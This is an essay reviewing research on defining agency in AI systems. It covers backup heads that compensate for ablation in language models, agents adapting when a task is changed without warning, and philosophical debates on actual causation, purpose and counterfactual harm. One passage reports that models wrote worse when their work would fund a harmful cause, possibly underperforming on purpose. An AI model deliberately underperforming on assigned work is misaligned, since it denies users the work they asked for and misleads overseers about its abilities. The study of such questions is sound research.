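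The components' contributions appeared to change linearly with the strength of the signal. Of the 81 components tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths reasonably well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fitted the pattern, and all seven opposed the name movers' signal.

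This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the components they tested. But they chose the components in the four models for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The brake comparison is also limited because, as the signal weakened and then reversed, many opposing components went past zero and began to support the right answer, which a brake can't do.

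*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that more than one process may be involved. The researchers removed ten of Pythia-410M's information-retrieving heads, one at a time. As they did, heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less and less, as the brake account predicts, while backup heads contributed more. The researchers then cut only the direct connections from these heads to selected later heads. The suppressing heads still weakened, but the backup heads no longer compensated. The two groups therefore seem to respond to different things.

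Parts of an intact network also oppose one another. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The effect is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

By late 2026, researchers had found compensation in many networks but disagreed about how it works. If removing a component activates a backup, the case resembles preemption, with the backup as the second assassin. If the removal instead stops another component from counteracting the first, there was no backup, so the case differs from that of the two assassins. In both cases, ablation underestimates the removed component's contribution.

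### Repairing an answer without adapting

A network that still answers "Mary" after losing three heads hasn't adapted in the sense of the definition, though it can seem purposeful because something inside it preserves the answer. Ablation interferes with a single run, like picking up the mouse after it has set off. The weights stay the same, and the remaining heads follow a fixed rule already contained in those weights.

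To test whether the network adapts, an experimenter would leave its heads alone and change the effects of its answers. Suppose a program deleted a file every time GPT-2 small answered "Mary". The network would keep answering "Mary", with or without its name movers, if its weights were frozen and it had no information about the file. Similarly, an emergency generator that keeps a lighthouse lit during a power cut would do so even if the light had started to lead ships onto the rocks.

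Redundancy can also occur in a system that does adapt. Suppose two parts of a robot can each detect that the cheese has moved. A researcher who disabled one would see no change in the robot's behavior and might wrongly conclude that the part had no role. But the robot would still follow the cheese, so she would have no reason to doubt that it was an agent.

### Changing what a language model's actions do

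Tests of whole language models come closer to the definition, though many of them measure something else. Everitt and colleagues compared eight models' performance on tower-building tasks with their abilities. They ran each task 30 times with each number of blocks, from three to five, and used 10,000 simulations per task and setting to estimate how well a model could have done at its best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to that estimate. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short on the measuring task.

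One of these tasks replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones, and in another test the tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. Both show how a model copes with setbacks. But the researchers didn't compare these runs with runs in which actions had different effects, so we can't tell from the results whether a model would have changed its policy.

Psychologists make that comparison with card-sorting tests. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number and works out the rule from being told "correct" or "incorrect". After enough correct matches, the rule changes without warning, so the same choice has a different result. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that every language model tested except DeepSeek made more correct matches than the human participants. In a related task in *Abstract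 representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), people and models that had inferred the hidden context reversed their responses after a single error.

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on more realistic tasks, which the agents complete by typing commands into a computer. They took a task that a model had solved, identified something the solution relied on, such as permission to save files in a particular folder, and changed it without telling the agent. They kept only changes that made a known solution fail but left the task solvable. This removes the most obvious backup, an old method that still works.

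This table gives success rates for some of the seven models on one set of 140 pairs of tasks, with five attempts at each task.

| Model | Original task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Average of all seven | 84.1% | 53.4% |

Agents rarely succeeded by avoiding the changed feature, so most successes on the changed tasks required a new approach. Telling the agents about the change recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. GPT-5.5 had some advantage, because the researchers discarded any changed task that it never solved.

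All seven models therefore adapted their behavior at least some of the time. Their failures don't rule them out as agents, since the definition requires only that some change would shift the policy. Whether this adaptation was a change of *policy* depends on how long a round is, as with the mouse's trips.

Training can change how a model handles unexpected changes to a task. After Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks, it solved 11% of the changed tasks in the test. When they included changed tasks in its training, it solved 28% to 30% of an unseen test set. This fits Kenton and colleagues' view that the training process adapts even where the finished network doesn't.

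These experiments changed the means of success but not its consequences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) varied the consequences. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and worked out a ranking for each model that predicted 94% of its other choices. They then gave each model writing tasks and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was on offer.

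Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to try harder, the resulting work won 76.8% of comparisons, so most had room to improve. This counts against overdetermination, the explanation that the request alone gave the models enough reason to do their best and a better prize added nothing. The models may not have believed in the prize, or a request may motivate them in a way that a distant benefit doesn't.

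Harmful causes did have an effect. Work that would raise money for one won only 40.5% of comparisons with work written from a prompt that mentioned no cause. The models may have written worse to avoid helping the cause, or the mention of something harmful may have disrupted their writing. An experimenter could separate these explanations by naming the same cause but telling the model that the cause would get the money whoever won. If the quality recovered, that would be evidence that the model had been responding to the consequences of its work.

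## Do counterexamples and repairs lead to a settled definition?

Most of the awkward cases so far could be repaired, for example by removing the guard or adding a variable for the mouse's muscles. Researchers have been repairing definitions of causation, purpose and harm in similar ways for decades, with mixed results.

### The stone soup argument

*Actual causation: a stone soup essay* (Glymour, Danks and colleagues, 2010) criticizes attempts to define what caused a particular event. Philosophers had started with the but-for test and added a condition each time somebody thought of a new example. The title comes from a folk tale in which a traveller boils a stone in a pot of water and persuades villagers to add vegetables until it becomes a real soup.

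Glymour and colleagues object that these examples are a minute fraction of the possible ones. To see why, suppose an effect either happens or doesn't, and depends on a few causes that are each present or absent. The table gives the number of different rules that could connect the causes to the effect.

| Number of causes | Possible rules | Rules left if we ignore differences in labelling |
|---|---|---|
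| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 256 | 14 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 222 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 616,126 |

The last column treats two rules as the same if they differ only in the order of the causes or in which value we call "present". Most famous examples have two or three causes, and people won't consult their intuitions about all 616,126 rules.

Larger cases also raise new puzzles. In one case from Glymour and colleagues, five ranchers vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay by the campfire. If the first two agree, they get their way. If the first votes one way and the other four vote the other way, the first gets his way. Otherwise the majority wins. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they all go.

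| Who votes differently | Result |
|---|---|
| nobody | go |
| the first rancher | stay |
| the second | go |
| the third | go |
| the second and the third | stay |

The first rancher's vote passes the but-for test. Changing the second and third votes together also changes the result, though changing either alone doesn't. Halpern's 2015 definition therefore counts the third rancher's vote to *stay* as part of a cause of the group's going. According to Sander Beckers's *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Halpern agrees that this is wrong and would add variables to the model to correct it. Beckers's own definition gets the expected answer without the added variables.

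Glymour and colleagues also see no reason to treat philosophers' intuitions about such cases as authoritative. They doubt that this method will find a correct account of causation, though they don't deny that one could exist.

The stone soup argument applies only partly to the adaptation definition. Kenton and colleagues also test the definition on a handful of small examples, including a mouse, a thermostat and a recommender, but their confidence in the algorithm rests on their main theorem, which covers graphs of any size that meet its assumptions. The argument does apply to the further assumption, which the theorem does not prove, that what the algorithm finds is what we ordinarily mean by an agent.

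### The search for a definition of causation continues

Halpern usually replies to such examples by saying that the model needs more variables. A modeller might then be able to get any answer by adding enough of them, and Halpern proved that this worry is partly right. Even if new variables preserve every relation between the old ones, adding them one after another can switch the answer to whether something is a cause between yes and no forever. If the model also ranks situations by how normal they are, then under suitable assumptions the answer can change only once, from yes to no.

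A lamp with three switches shows what remains in dispute. Each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1, and the lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. One switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1. The two matching switches seem to have caused the lamp to be on, and the odd one seems not to have. The 2015 definition gives the same result, provided the model contains only the switches and the lamp.

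We could equivalently say that the lamp is on if at least one position is unused. Suppose the model includes a variable for each position that records whether it is unused. Position 1 is in use, so we hold its variable at "used" and move the odd switch from 1 to 0. Every position is now marked as used in the model, so the lamp goes off and the odd switch now counts as a cause.

Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017), in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, regard this as a defect, because equivalent descriptions of a system should lead to the same verdict. Halpern thinks the two descriptions give different explanations of why the lamp is on, and that the verdict should differ. His reply is convincing if the lamp contains a detector for each position, since someone could then jam one of them. If "unused" is only a way of describing the switches, it is hard to see what holding it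 fixed would mean.

Gössler and colleagues call the cycle of examples and repairs "TEGAR", for "textbook example guided analysis refinement". They recommend that researchers first agree on general requirements for a definition, such as giving the same verdict for equivalent models, and only then look for one that meets them.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, also tries to avoid starting from examples. He asks what statements about actual causes are useful for, and answers that they help people learn and communicate causal models. Someone who isn't sure of every detail of a model should also consider simpler versions with some arrows removed. Beckers counts an event as an actual cause if the effect depends on it in at least one suitable simplification. In the case of Suzy and Billy, he removes the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle. The bottle then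 breaks if Suzy's rock hits it, and may or may not break otherwise, so her throw counts as a cause.

A year later, in *Productive Actual Causation*, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) tested this definition on the examples. In one, a switch sends current through one of two circuits, either of which lights the same lamp. They think the switch isn't a cause of the light, because it only selects the route. Their table, shown in part below, compares several definitions, including one that Beckers and Joost Vennekens published in 2018. "Yes" means that a definition gives the verdict Lee and Bareinboim expect.

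| Definition | Switch | Suzy and Billy | Two sufficient causes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Pearl, all versions | no | yes | yes |
| Beckers and Vennekens | yes | no | yes |
| Beckers, 2025 | no | yes | yes |
| Lee and Bareinboim | yes | yes | yes |

Lee and Bareinboim require every step between cause and effect to be a cause itself, and they reject a candidate if its alternative would have brought about the effect in the same sense. This gives the correct answer in all three cases. However, they say in a footnote that early preemption, as in the story of the two assassins, has the same structure as a switch. Lewis's 1973 theory handled early preemption, but by Lee and Bareinboim's reasoning, the shot that killed the dictator doesn't count as a cause unless the model includes something more to distinguish the case from a switch. They accept this and say that telling the two apart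 is the modeller's job.

Agreement about examples doesn't settle which kind of theory is right either. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther proposed a theory of "factual difference-making" to replace counterfactual theories, partly because it did well on the known problem cases. Ackermans (2025), in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*, constructed a fully counterfactual theory that gives the same verdicts in all the scenarios Andreas and Günther discuss.

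People sometimes disagree even about whether an example is a problem for a definition. In their review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour offered a simple counterexample to his 2015 definition. They report that Halpern accepts the conclusion they find untenable.

Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026) narrow the question in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*. They consider only a single sequence of actions and look for the action that directly brought about an effect. They check their answer with a modified but-for test, which removes the cause, then any backup that takes over, and so on until no cause is left. They prove that, under certain conditions, either the effect then disappears or the remaining actions are no longer possible. They acknowledge that this is limited support for their definition, since one that always picked the last action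 would also pass the test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that forty years of debate have cast doubt on any *simple* counterfactual analysis, while refinements have multiplied. The debate hasn't produced a definition that everyone accepts, but it has produced better tools. For example, *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends the idea of holding selected facts fixed to settings without structural equations.

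### Purpose as flexible behaviour

The adaptation definition has a closer precedent in the attempts to define purpose that followed Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's wartime essay on feedback. The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff proposed one of the most precise in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He called it *directive correlation*. It requires an earlier event *c* that affects both the surroundings, *E*, and the system's response, *R*, so that the two always match. In simplified form, the goal *G* comes about only for matching pairs:

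$$G(R_c,\, E_{c'}) = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad c = c'$$

Suppose the mouse is on a dry floor, and each morning the experimenter picks a side for the cheese. Her choice determines both where the cheese is and, through the smell, which way the mouse goes. The direction that succeeds today would have failed if she had picked the other side. A rock that happens to fit a pipe doesn't qualify, because no earlier event determined both their sizes.

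Sommerhoff distinguished correlations that arise through evolution, through learning and from moment to moment, much as Everitt later distinguished inherited agency from agency that is an agent's own. But a thermostat satisfies Sommerhoff's definition, since a cold night affects both the room and the heater. His definition depends on whether the response would fit different events, while the adaptation definition depends on whether the rule for responding would change if responses had different effects.

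The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite suggested a looser criterion in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). On his account, goal-directed behaviour is *plastic*, meaning that it reaches the goal in a variety of circumstances. He didn't require it to use a variety of methods.

Backups cause opposite problems for these two definitions. If a guard carries the mouse to the cheese whichever way the mouse goes, mismatched pairs also succeed, so Sommerhoff's condition fails and the mouse no longer seems to have a purpose. The same guard would get a clockwork toy to the cheese in every circumstance, which satisfies Braithwaite's condition, so the toy seems to have a purpose.

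Plasticity alone would also count a marble in a bowl as goal-directed, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever we release it. Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), excluded such cases by requiring *independence*: the part of the system that corrects a disturbance must be able to vary separately from the disturbance. The marble fails this requirement because its distance from the bottom determines the force that returns it. A heater in a cold room, in contrast, can be on or off, and a thermostat is needed to match it to the temperature.

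This works only if we agree on which laws to take as given. Tilting the bowl would change the force on the marble. If we take the thermostat's wiring as given, the heater depends on the temperature as strictly as the force depends on the marble's position. Nagel needed a distinction between laws of nature and the way a particular system is organised, and his critics could always ask where to draw it. Researchers face the same question today when they choose which variables to call mechanisms.

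Israel Scheffler raised a different objection in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). A cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. If purpose requires signals from the goal, the cat has no purpose, because there is no mouse to send them. Defining purpose by what the cat would do if a mouse were there gives it the goal of catching a mouse, but also gives it goals it isn't pursuing. The cat would drink a bowl of cream if there were one, yet it isn't crouching there for cream.

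Scheffler suggested looking to the past instead. A baby that at first cries only from discomfort may later cry in order to bring its mother, because crying has brought her before. The adaptation definition can treat the cat the same way. Having learned to wait there because mice came out, the cat would learn to wait elsewhere if they started using another hole, but not if the cream were moved.

The debate gradually ended without agreement, partly because its participants wanted different things. Sommerhoff and Nagel were mainly trying to describe how living things are organised, and they welcomed the thermostat as a model. Scheffler wanted to understand ordinary purposes, including those that can never be achieved. In the 1970s attention shifted to why a behaviour exists at all. Larry Wright proposed that an animal does something for the sake of a goal if doing it tends to bring about the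 goal and the animal does it *because* of that tendency.

That "because" is very close to the one Kenton and colleagues try to test. Their definition excludes the marble without requiring independence, because the marble would roll to the bottom whatever the consequences. So the earlier counterexamples improved the definitions, although they never led to agreement on one.

### Harm when somebody else would have done it

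Definitions of harm have had an especially direct encounter with backups. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a quantity that a machine could try to keep low:

$$\text{harm} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})\big]$$

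Here *U* measures how well off a person is, and the comparison is with what would have happened to the *same* person under some default action, such as no treatment.

In their main example, half of all untreated patients die. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both give a survival rate of 80%. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 lives per patient, compared with zero for the first. Richens, Beard and Thompson also used the measure to choose drug doses, and found doses that did less harm without being less effective.

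Suppose a thief steals a woman's bicycle a minute before a second thief would have taken it. She would have lost it anyway, so by this formula the first thief did her no harm.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), use actual causation to avoid this result. Roughly, an action harms someone if three conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for them than some default level of well-being.
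2. The action, rather than an alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.
3. The alternative would not have left them even worse off.

If we hold fixed that the second thief didn't take the bicycle, the loss depends on the first thief, so he caused it. Without him she would have been just as badly off, but no worse, so the third condition also holds, and he harmed her.

Setting aside the default level, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern say that their verdict can differ from the older account's only when switching to the alternative makes no difference to how well off the person is, which is where the but-for test fails. This repair is unusually tidy because it leaves the ordinary cases alone. But it also brings in whatever is unsettled about actual causation, and someone has to choose the default. If bicycles in that town rarely last a week, for example, it is unclear whether her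 default is having one.

The older account is still useful. A hospital comparing two treatments needs a number it can calculate in advance, and cases like the thieves waiting in line will seldom affect that comparison. But a court has to consider the waiting thieves when it decides whether the first thief owes compensation.

### Refuting a definition or using it

People who treat a definition as a claim about what something really is think one clear counterexample refutes it. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, say the case of Suzy and Billy refutes the but-for test. Not everyone agrees, since they mention that David Coady defended the simple account in 2004.

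Some counterexamples are harder to dismiss. In *What Does It Take To Make A Difference?*, Beckers argues that one of Andreas and Günther's definitions allows an event to cause something that isn't downstream of it in the causal graph. He calls the counterexample conclusive because nobody, including Andreas and Günther, could accept that result. It violates a general principle, so the objection doesn't depend on anyone's intuition about assassins or rocks.

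Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and thinks the most anyone can do is show that it is useful. Similarly, Everitt said in the online discussion of *Discovering Agents* that such causal diagrams are mainly valuable for clarifying concepts like influence and incentive, because they let people state the assumptions behind an informal argument in a simple formal language.

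Leventov replied that the paper refers to "empirical data" and "real systems", which implies a goal beyond clarity. He also suggested replacing "agent" with "consequentialist", which would avoid arguments about whether an ant or a frozen neural network is an agent. The change wouldn't help with the harnessed mouse, which still chooses by consequences even though nobody can see this from its steps.

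If a counterexample refutes the definition, the important redundancy cases are those that survive every change an experimenter could make. Unlike the two feeders and the removable guard, the toy with an adaptive controller on standby is such a case. But many people will accept that the toy is an agent, so it is a much less decisive counterexample than an effect without a causal path from its cause.

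The standby controller hardly matters to someone who only wants a reliable tool, because predictions about the toy will be right until the controller breaks. The test is more troublesome when it gives a wrong answer that nobody notices, which could happen with the Q-learning program whose guard tossed a coin, or the mouse with ten feeders. Neither case refutes the definition, but a safety researcher could overlook an agent in either one.

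The tool view also has a weakness, because it lets us avoid almost any objection by stating an assumption. For example, assuming that only real decisions adapt for a purpose rules out false positives by definition. So we need evidence of usefulness that doesn't depend on the assumptions being true by definition. The content recommender is reasonable evidence, because the mechanised graph revealed a risk that an earlier analysis had missed.

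The harnessed mouse should worry people on both sides. The case violates a requirement of the kind that Gössler and colleagues recommend, that a system shouldn't gain or lose an agent merely because a modeller records one more variable. Halpern proved limits on how often added variables change a verdict about causation, but Kenton had no comparable result for agency. Without one, two careful experimenters can study the same mouse and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.
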